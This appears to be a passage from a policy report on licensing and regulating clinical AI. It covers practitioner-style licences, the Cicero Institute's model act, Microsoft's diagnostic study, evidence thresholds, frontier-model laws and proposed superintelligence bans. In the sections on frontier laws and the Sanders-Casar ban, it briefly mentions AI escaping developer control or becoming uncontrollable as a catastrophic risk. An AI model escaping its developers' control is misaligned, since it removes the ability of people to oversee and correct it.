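| Who licenses | Ideally a federal digital licensing board | A new federal office | A state official |
| Evidence | AI board exams, then a supervised pilot | Doctors' exams, then supervised practice | State benchmarks, then about two years on a provisional licence |
| Scope | Listed functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting | Tasks the company has validated, within its licence class |
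| Renewal | Annual retest | Every one or two years | Annual performance report |
| Discipline | Probation, compulsory fixes, suspension or revocation | Ongoing monitoring, with enforcement by states | Fines, restrictions, suspension or revocation |
| Who pays for harm | Clinician and hospital, or the developer if the AI is more autonomous | At least partly the institution using the AI | The company, which must carry insurance |

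### A licence like a nurse practitioner's

Bressman and colleagues think device law fits generative AI poorly, partly because several companies may share control of one product, according to Dattani (2025), in *From Software to Practitioner*. They would instead have a developer obtain a core licence for its base model, in stages that Penn LDI sets out:

1. The model passes technical tests of each skill it will need, a kind of national board examination for AI.
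2. It completes a "residency", a supervised pilot at health systems accredited for the purpose.
3. The licence lists what the model may do, for which patients and with how much supervision.
4. Each hospital's AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally, and can switch the model off if its results are poor.
5. The model retakes updated tests every year. A board investigates complaints and keeps a public database of disciplined models.

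The fourth stage copies the rules for surgeons, who need a hospital's permission for particular operations as well as a state licence. A hospital without a heart specialist might let the model read chest scans but not adjust heart drugs.

If Congress didn't create a federal board, existing bodies could share the work. The FDA would assess models before use, so developers wouldn't have to apply in all 50 states, and state medical boards would handle discipline. This division suits software less well than doctors, because a faulty model has the same fault in every state, whereas a careless doctor is a local problem. If Ohio suspended a model and Indiana did not, one of them would probably be wrong. Bressman and colleagues would add a federal body to coordinate the states, and it would need the power to settle such disagreements.

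Liability would depend on the AI's autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, while the developer would become liable as the AI gained independence in lower-risk work. It is reasonable to hold whoever controls a decision liable for it, but this rule would leave developers with the least liability for the most dangerous functions, even when a supervisor could not realistically have caught the error.

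A core licence may also cover the wrong thing, because a base model can behave quite differently once a hospital gives it new instructions or connects it to patient records. Bergman made this point to Penn LDI about a White House order on reviewing powerful models, saying that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

In an editorial in the same journal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) welcomed the proposal as a "clever thought experiment". They agreed that generative models make mistakes resembling human ones, such as gaps in knowledge and lapses in judgement, but doubted that licensing could entirely replace central regulation and wondered whether boards could acquire the necessary expertise.

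### The rural clinic

Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. Before an AI could provide primary care there, it would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases.

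If the AI did well, it would receive a one- or two-year licence for that setting. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. A patient who now waits weeks for an appointment could have an online visit with the AI, which would handle routine problems immediately and refer anything serious or outside its scope to a human.

Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services to run the scheme, and developers' fees would fund it. The office's certification would bind the states, but they would keep control of scope of practice, supervision and enforcement.

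Bergman argues that AI can relieve the shortage of doctors in two ways. It can make existing clinicians more productive, but the number of clinicians limits the gain, and seeing more patients may burn them out. It can also take over part of their work with little or no supervision, which Bergman considers the only way to add real capacity.

The licence in the example falls between these two. Suppose that of 100 visits, the AI passes 20 to a clinician, and 40 of the rest end in a prescription that a clinician must approve. A clinician is still involved in 60 visits, but if a full visit takes 20 minutes and an approval takes two, the clinician spends 480 minutes instead of 2,000. The clinic could therefore save a lot of clinician time without giving the AI full autonomy, though much of the saving depends on approvals so quick that they may catch few errors.

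### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute is a conservative think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Its August 2026 text would license companies, rather than models, as "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Providers". The institute posted a slightly later version on 25 September.

Software that only supplies information would need no licence, while fully autonomous software always would. Software that acts under supervision would generally need one, unless it provides preventive care without ordering drugs, tests or devices. Software that gives advice would need one only in critical or urgent cases where people reasonably rely on the advice in place of independent judgement. The rule on advice could cover software that device law does not. For example, a chatbot that tells people with asthma whether to go to hospital might need a licence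 even if its maker disclaims any medical purpose.

An application would proceed as follows:

1. The company names a doctor as medical director and shows that it has malpractice insurance and a bond of at least $50,000.
2. The state has 30 days to check that the application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the plan needs a research ethics review.
3. If the state misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. This licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides.
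4. A provisional licence normally lasts at least two years, a period the act calls a sandbox. The state can limit the number of patients, the places and the conditions treated, and can require doctors to review cases.
5. The company gets a full licence if its AI performs at least as well as a "reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. It can apply early if its results are clearly good enough.

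A deadline is reasonable, since a slow regulator can put a small company out of business without refusing it a licence. The automatic licence is a bad way to enforce the deadline, because an AI could start treating patients before any official had finished reading the evidence. The state could refund the fee instead, or the company could ask a court to order a decision.

The sandbox's limits on location and patient numbers have a broad exception. With a doctor's referral, a company could ignore them for any consenting patient who lives in an area short of health professionals, has several chronic conditions, or can't see a suitable clinician in time. These are the patients most in need of care, but they include many of the sickest, and there are enough of them to make the cap on numbers almost meaningless. The exception was broader still in the version introduced in the Iowa Legislature,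 *House Study Bill 766*, where it overrode every sandbox restriction, including a requirement for doctors to review cases.

#### Who can restrict an AI provider

The state official who issues licences could restrict one company's provisional licence without the advisory board's approval. But a general rule or benchmark that materially narrowed what AI providers may do, or created a new barrier to entry, would need the votes of two-thirds of the board. The official would also have to find substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. Any four of the board's nine members could block the rule, and the act reserves four seats for experts in fields such as AI, health technology and patient safety. An official who wanted to set a maximum rate of missed heart attacks for every company might therefore need six votes.

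The institute justifies the supermajority by arguing that established professions use licensing to keep out competitors, and they sometimes do. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, after the board had driven cheaper teeth-whitening services out of business. But the act already bars other licensing boards from restricting licensed AI providers, and lets the governor dismiss any member of the new board at will. The supermajority therefore adds little protection against doctors' self-interest and makes it much harder to respond to a real danger.

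#### Who pays

Insurers that cover a medically necessary service from a human could not refuse to cover it solely because an AI delivered it. IDx-DR's maker waited years for reliable payment, so this matters commercially. State programmes would normally pay a fixed sum per patient or pay by results, which would stop a company from billing for millions of unnecessary chats. But a fixed sum rewards a company for doing less, such as by not referring a patient to a specialist.

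To prevent this, the act imposes a duty of loyalty to the patient and requires companies to keep a record of each version of their software for two years. But the record does not have to include a third party's "black box", such as a general-purpose language model. Investigators could therefore read the instructions a company gave the model and still be unable to reproduce its output.

An injured patient would have a clearer claim than under present law. The act recognises a provider-patient relationship when a patient reasonably relies on a licensed AI, so the company would owe a professional duty of care. The patient could argue that a competent doctor would have sent her to hospital. She would not have to find the defect in a neural network.

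But during the sandbox the act caps non-economic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain and disability rather than bills and lost wages. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or worse, and the act leaves each state to set the amount. The cap would protect companies when least is known about the safety of their AI. Iowa's bill was fairer in this respect, because it used the limit the state already applies to malpractice claims against human providers.

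#### A service or a device?

The act describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device". It compares some AI services to tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. A federal court in Texas gave the comparison some support in March 2025, when it struck down an FDA rule that treated such tests as devices. But a laboratory test depends on trained staff in one place, while a company can copy software everywhere. A state can't waive federal device law, even by calling the software a provider, and the same limit applies to Utah's pilots. The act states that it doesn't authorise anything federal law expressly prohibits.

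#### What the states have done

Legislators introduced versions of the act in Idaho and Iowa in March 2026, and neither passed. The Idaho House Business Committee shelved the bill after questions about human oversight and hacking (*Minutes*, 2026). In Iowa, a group of House members advanced it, although only the institute's lobbyist spoke in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). A doctors' group wanted a trained human to remain as a safety check. In *House Bill 945*, an analysis for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) objected to a new board, fees and barriers to entry.

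More states may consider licensing AI as a practitioner. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which distributes model bills to state legislators, posted a draft of the *Clinical AI Services Act*.

Delaware's House, by contrast, voted 38 to 0 to bar AI from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate. Its wording, as reported, would not obviously stop the state from creating a new kind of licence for AI, as the Cicero Institute proposes.

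### Where the comparison with doctors breaks down

A licensing board can learn more from a person's exam result than from a model's. Someone who passes has also spent years in medical school, and people who know a lot about meningitis can usually tell when a patient isn't following the conversation. Software can have the knowledge without the other skill. In 2021 the examiners abolished the part of the US exam in which actors played patients, so the exam no longer tests that skill directly. The AI in Bergman's clinic would need it to take histories from patients.

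The median is also easy to beat. Language models were already scoring well above the pass mark on practice questions in 2023. If every serious applicant beats the median, the exam can't distinguish a good system from a dangerous one, and regulators would have to rely almost entirely on the supervised period to do so.

That period is practical if it happens only once. A doctor who spends ten minutes on each of 5,000 cases needs about 830 hours, or 21 working weeks. Repeating the full review at 1,000 clinics would occupy more than 400 doctors for a year. A better plan would be one large review followed by perhaps 200 cases at each clinic, which would occupy about 17 doctors for a year and still show whether the AI worked well for local patients.

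Scale also changes the risk. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see 20 patients a year with an uncommon disease, and each doctor has a 1% chance of holding a dangerous misconception about it. About ten doctors will be wrong, and about 200 patients a year will get bad treatment. If one model treats all 20,000 patients and has the same 1% chance of holding that misconception, the expected number of victims is still 200, but the actual number will be either zero or 20,000. A second opinion won't help if the other clinic uses the same model.

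Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that the same scale makes errors easier to find and correct. A pattern that no doctor would notice in 20 patients might be obvious in 20,000, and a single update could protect all of them. This works only if somebody collects the outcomes and the number of patients grows slowly enough for the pattern to appear before thousands have been hurt.

Frequent updates are a problem for licensing too. Annual retesting would miss some versions, and a company could enter the Cicero Institute's sandbox with one model and earn a full licence with a quite different one. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat for every version, but supervised practice is not, so a regulator would have to decide which updates are big enough to require more of it.

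Finally, the threat of losing a licence deters doctors but can't deter software, so discipline has to fall on the company, as it would under the Cicero Institute's act. The penalty also has to be large. Iowa's bill allowed fines of up to $1,000 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a month would cost at most about $30,000. A month's suspension would cost a company with annual revenue of $200 million about $17 million in revenue.

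A regulator may not dare to suspend a successful product. When a board suspends a doctor, colleagues can usually take over the patients. If one AI were the only source of primary care in 300 rural clinics, suspending it would close them all at once. The Cicero Institute's act requires a plan for winding down a service, but the details mostly concern patient data, bonds and insurance. A licence should also require a tested earlier version to fall back on, and human clinicians who can see urgent cases.

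### Combining professional duties with product standards

Joshua Sharfstein, formerly the FDA's second-ranking official, rejects the idea that AI agents are like clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports Sharfstein's view that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. Sharfstein wants independent checks on companies' claims and more attention to how patients use the product. An agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs may be safe when a patient's own doctor recommends it but riskier when anyone can download it.

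AMA policy rules out licensing AI as a physician, but the AMA's October 2026 framework would let an AI system earn authority to perform a particular clinical function. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) contrasts this with the Cicero Institute's act, which licenses a provider rather than a function. It also objects that the act shields the medical director, the only doctor in the arrangement, from automatic liability for the AI's decisions.

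California's SB 903, which the legislature sent to the governor in September 2026, would combine the two kinds of regulation. Under the bill, an AI could talk with psychotherapy patients by itself if the FDA had authorised it for that use, but a licensed professional would still have to approve any diagnosis or treatment plan. The AI could score a standard questionnaire but not interpret the score. TechNet, an industry group, complained of "a clinician bottleneck" in a field short of clinicians.

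In a combined system for Bergman's clinic, the FDA could test each significant version of the AI against fixed error limits, including limits for emergencies. The state would decide which tasks the AI may perform and when a clinician must approve them. The clinic would check the AI's results on local patients, and the company would owe those patients a doctor's duty of care.

This would cost more than a single licence and delay some useful products, and each regulator might assume that the other had checked something important. But the parts do different jobs. A product test can show how often the AI misses a heart attack, which a professional licence can't do without becoming a product test itself. Professional rules can specify who must follow up when the AI tells a patient to see a specialist and the nearest one is 200 miles away.

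## Proposals for medical AI that outperforms doctors

The licensing proposals would mostly measure AI against a competent human clinician, but Microsoft wants to build a system that outperforms clinicians. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 30 June 2025) reported that the company's diagnostic software had solved up to 85% of a set of very hard cases, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors.

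### Microsoft's 304 cases

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built the test from 304 consecutive teaching cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. Each case became an exercise in finding a diagnosis from very little information:

1. The doctor or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. The doctor or AI asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file answers, and invents plausible results for any test missing from the published case.
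3. The doctor or AI commits to one diagnosis. A second language model grades it from one to five against the published answer, and a four or five counts as correct. Microsoft's own doctors checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five.
4. Software adds up the cost of the tests and visits.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five members of a medical team. For example, one ranks the possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without MAI-DxO, blamed an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

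| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, a cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the diagnostic ability therefore came from o3, and MAI-DxO's main contribution was to save money.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Microsoft also barred them from using search engines, language models or other online sources, which was sensible because they might have found the published answers. But doctors at work can look things up and ask colleagues. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether it would be fairer to compare the AI with a whole hospital team.

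A weaker objection is that the AI's scores cover all 304 cases while the doctors' cover only the newest 56. The AI did at least as well on those 56, and the journal published most of them after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

The most serious problem is that every patient in the test was ill. The Stack, a technology news site, asked in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses". "Zebra" is medical slang for a rare disease. Suppose 1,000 people see a family doctor about tiredness and one has a rare cancer. A program that wrongly suspected a rare disease in 3% of the others would send about 30 people for scans or biopsies while looking for the one with cancer. Microsoft's study can't show whether MAI-DxO would do this.

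### Evidence since 2025

A comment in Nature Medicine, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), compares eight studies from 2024 to 2026. AI outscored doctors in all of them. Goh and colleagues (in 2024 and again in 2025) and McDuff and colleagues (2025) also tested doctors who had the AI to help them:

| Study and task | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024: diagnostic reasoning, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
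| Goh, 2025: choosing treatment and next steps, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025: right diagnosis among ten guesses, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the 2024 study, doctors without AI scored 18 points below the AI alone, and using it raised doctors' scores by only 2 points. In the 2025 study by the same group, using AI closed nearly all of the gap. Human involvement can therefore lose most of a better system's advantage, but doesn't always. The doctors used the AI as an aid rather than approving or vetoing its decisions, so these results are only indirect evidence about human review. Five or six written cases are also a tiny sample of medicine.

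Two of the 2026 studies came closer to real practice. Brodeur and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model give second opinions on 76 real emergency cases, using text alone. It got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 51 of them, compared with 42 for doctors. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber and colleagues tested an agent called MIRA that searched patient records, requested procedures and made a diagnosis by itself. In 311 past emergency cases, its diagnosis was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for doctors. But it requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures, though doctors requested fewer (38.3%), and the cases covered just eight diagnoses.

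These results probably understate what AI can do now, because o1 dates from 2024 and newer models are much stronger. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre that such systems are starting to look like useful second-opinion tools. That assessment is modest for software that beats doctors in tests, but it is reasonable because none of the eight studies measured whether patients did better.

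Good diagnosis doesn't guarantee safe advice either. The same Nature Medicine comment describes a test by Wu and colleagues (2025), who gave 31 language models 100 real questions that family doctors had sent to specialists. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Scores on other medical tests predicted safety only moderately well. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* cites the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues, who argue that exam-style benchmarks can't measure clinical ability.

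### Why agreement with doctors is the wrong test

Regulators often judge clinical AI by how often it agrees with doctors, which works while doctors have better judgment than the AI. Utah's acne pilot, for example, requires 95% agreement before the software can prescribe without prior review.

Suppose doctors make the right decision in 800 of 1,000 cases. One program copies them perfectly, including their mistakes. Another is right in the same 800 cases and in 150 of the 200 that the doctors got wrong. The copy agrees with the doctors 100% of the time, and the better program at most 85%. A rule requiring 95% agreement with doctors would allow the copy and exclude the better program, even though the better program makes 150 more correct decisions.

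Doctors also disagree with each other, so an AI can't agree closely with all of them. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, 228 anaesthetists graded the health of 20 invented patients on a standard scale. Only five patients got the same grade from at least 70% of the anaesthetists. In *AI Decision-Making Performance in Maternal–Fetal Medicine*, 22 specialists in high-risk pregnancy rated advice from two chatbots. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called kappa (0 is no more than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.23 for ChatGPT-4's advice and about zero for Gemini's.

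Researchers can get around this by using the most popular answer as the standard, as *Artificial intelligence advancements for orthopaedic clinical reasoning* does, though the study cautions that this answer may not be the best one. Agreement is still useful for deciding which cases to investigate, but researchers need another way to determine who was right.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on doctors' opinions

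The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigns patients to the AI or to ordinary care, then counts deaths, complications and recoveries. Such a trial would work even if no doctor understood the AI's reasoning. It would have to be large, however, because the AI and the doctor will treat most patients the same way, and those patients' outcomes provide no evidence about which is better.

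A smaller trial would randomise only the patients about whom the AI and the doctor disagree. Suppose they disagree about 8% of patients, and 10% of those patients do badly if the clinic follows the doctor, compared with 5% if it follows the AI. Researchers would need about 870 such patients, whom they could find among roughly 11,000. If they randomised everyone instead, and 2% of all patients did badly under ordinary care, they would need about 35,000 patients.

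An ethics committee wouldn't allow a trial to choose at random between the doctor's advice and the AI's every time they disagree. If the doctor suspects a heart attack and the AI suggests sending the patient home, the patient should stay. The trial would therefore provide little evidence about the AI's most surprising reassurances, which are also its most dangerous.

Researchers could often check an AI's original diagnosis against a later biopsy, operation or cancer registry entry, as they could for the patients DERM clears. But those results may arrive two years later, when the company is selling a different model. The company could run the new model on the old scans and compare its answers with the known results. This wouldn't work for conversations, because the new model might have asked the patient different questions.

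An independent auditor should hold the test cases instead of the company. The auditor could keep several thousand confirmed cases secret, test every new version of the AI on them and publish the serious errors. With access to logs, the auditor could also check whether the company had left out patients who made its results look worse. This would cost far less than a new trial for each version, though it couldn't show how patients respond to the AI's advice.

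### Proving that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000

By the rule of three, a system would have to treat about 30,000 patients without one serious error to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000. Each error raises the number:

| Serious errors found | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | about 47,000 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 105,000 |

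Even a good system would often fail the smallest of these tests. If its true error rate were 1 in 20,000, twice as safe as required, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 patients without an error. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the regulator would need to test it on roughly 195,000 patients and allow up to 12 errors.

If the limit is instead one miss per 10,000 emergencies, and 1 visit in 100 is an emergency, the smallest possible test requires about 3 million visits.

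A chatbot as popular as ChatGPT could reach 3 million conversations about health very quickly, but it would be hard to find out what happened to the users afterwards. A hospital system has good records but far fewer patients. Chatbot companies and hospitals would have to link their data, with patients' consent, and neither has much reason to do so unless a regulator requires it.

Nobody should expose 195,000 people to an untested system to get this evidence. Staged autonomy limits the harm by halting use of the system early if it is much worse than expected. Suppose the first stage allows up to 5,000 patients and ends at the third serious error. A system with a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, would be stopped about 88% of the time. A system at the limit would be stopped only about 1.4% of the time. Passing this stage would justify letting the system treat more people,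 though it wouldn't prove that the system was safe.

Early stages should also favour actions that a doctor can undo. An AI could sensibly be allowed to order another blood test before anyone reviews the case, but not to remove a kidney. Even a cautious-looking decision to wait six months can do irreversible harm if it lets a cancer spread, so a regulator would have to count reassuring a patient as an action.

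Current device law would let the FDA consider most of this evidence, but few legal proposals would require it. Proposals written specifically for medical superintelligence are hard to find. The closest is probably the Cicero Institute's model licensing bill, which would require AI to "meet or exceed human safety benchmarks" but has no separate tests for a system that is right where doctors are wrong. The institute's summary, *Unleashing Clinical AI*, presents the bill as a way for start-ups to deploy highly autonomous products without waiting years for federal clearance. Most other proposals about superintelligence are general AI laws that would affect medicine indirectly.

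### What frontier-model laws leave out

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

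Illinois's SB 315 is similar and starts at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

A typical medical AI company would have no duties under these laws, because it is too small and doesn't train frontier models. If it builds a diagnostic product on OpenAI's model, the duties fall on OpenAI, which would have to explain how it prevents the model from causing a catastrophe and, in Illinois, pay for an outside audit. OpenAI wouldn't have to show that the model can diagnose conditions such as heart attacks.

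California's definition of catastrophic risk shows that these laws aren't written for ordinary medical errors. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a faulty update made a medical model miss 2,000 heart attacks, many more than 50 people might die, but the definition wouldn't cover those deaths because careless misdiagnosis isn't on the list.

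Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks transparency laws are no longer enough, though not because of clinical errors. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside experts would test the largest developers' models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A government agency could block a model that failed. Amodei compares this to aircraft inspection, but inspectors check whether a plane does its ordinary job safely, whereas a model could pass all four tests and still give bad advice about asthma.

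These laws are still useful to patients, who, like everyone else, would suffer in an engineered epidemic. But they can't substitute for device law, and a company shouldn't advertise compliance with them as evidence of medical safety.

### Restricted access to biology skills

Some companies already limit who can use their models' strongest biology capabilities. Anthropic released one model under two names in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.

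Medicine and weapons development can require the same knowledge. A researcher designing a vaccine may need to know which mutations help a virus evade immunity, and so may someone trying to make the virus worse. Restricted access lets the researcher ask about these mutations and keeps most other people out. It would probably hinder ordinary care very little, because a doctor treating pneumonia or high blood pressure doesn't need to modify a pathogen. It could be a bigger problem for an infectious disease specialist whose hospital doesn't qualify as a research organisation and whose legitimate questions trigger the safeguards.

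Anthropic's access rules are company policy, and they depend on who the user is, not on the quality of the model's medical advice. They also complicate testing. If a device maker validated its product on Mythos and then sold it running on Fable, the safeguards might block answers that the trial had included, so the maker would have to test the version that patients will use.

### A ban on superintelligence

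Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders's office announced on 3 September 2026, would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. It hasn't become law. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a copy of the sponsors' press release, the penalties would be up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

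Whether the ban would cover medical superintelligence depends on how superintelligence is defined. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release instead refers to AI that exceeds humans "across most domains", and mentions no exemption for medicine.

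A program that reads retinal photographs would be legal under either wording, however accurate it became. A system that surpassed doctors in every specialty but could do nothing else would probably be legal under the press release's wording, since medicine doesn't cover most domains. It might be illegal under the summary's wording, because medicine includes a very broad range of tasks.

Another part of the bill is a more practical threat to medical AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate such research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw them. If that is right, a hospital might break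 the law by using a diagnostic product that runs on one of these models, even if the product only reads chest scans. Congress could exempt medical products that can't use the underlying model's other abilities, but someone would have to verify that they can't.

The bill's sponsors argue that nobody knows how to control AI that is more capable than humans, and that it could kill countless people. On that view, a medical benefit doesn't justify building the system, just as a useful by-product wouldn't justify a private nuclear weapon. The argument is strong if a general superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but much weaker for a specialised medical system that can't write its own successor or break into a computer. The bill would be easier to defend if it clearly distinguished between the two.

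### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei proposed a slower pace instead of a ban on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main elements:

- companies would assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
- independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's;
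- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable; and
- a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

None of this would test a model's medical advice. The waiting period would apply to building the next model, so hospitals could presumably use the current one in the meantime. Amodei thinks a full pause would be neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. In an earlier essay, quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

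Some critics consider the plan too weak, and others consider it too restrictive. Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that Amodei asserts AI's benefits instead of arguing for them, and calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that heavy rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors. Less competition could also hurt medical developers, since a start-up with only two or three possible suppliers can't easily insist on a fixed version of a model or advance notice of changes.

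### What delay could cost patients

Suppose a better diagnostic system would prevent 20,000 deaths a year, and a pause delayed it by two years. The delay would lead to 40,000 deaths. Suppose the pause also reduced the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. On average, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut that probability by more than 0.04 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people who disagree about the danger will keep disagreeing about the pause. A permanent ban is harder to justify, because the deaths from delay would continue every year. After 20 years they would reach 400,000, and the ban would have to cut the probability by more than 0.4 percentage points.

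This calculation assumes that patients benefit as soon as a company finishes a model, but new medical technology takes time to reach them. Five years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR, AI screening was still reaching few patients with diabetes. Waiting 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor would add little to a delay that long.

A pause in development could help with testing, provided that existing models stayed legal. Companies now replace models every few months, so a two-year trial of patient outcomes ends with results for a model that its maker no longer sells. If development slowed, researchers could finish the trial while hospitals still used the model. The Sanders and Casar bill might remove this benefit if it outlawed models that hospitals already use.
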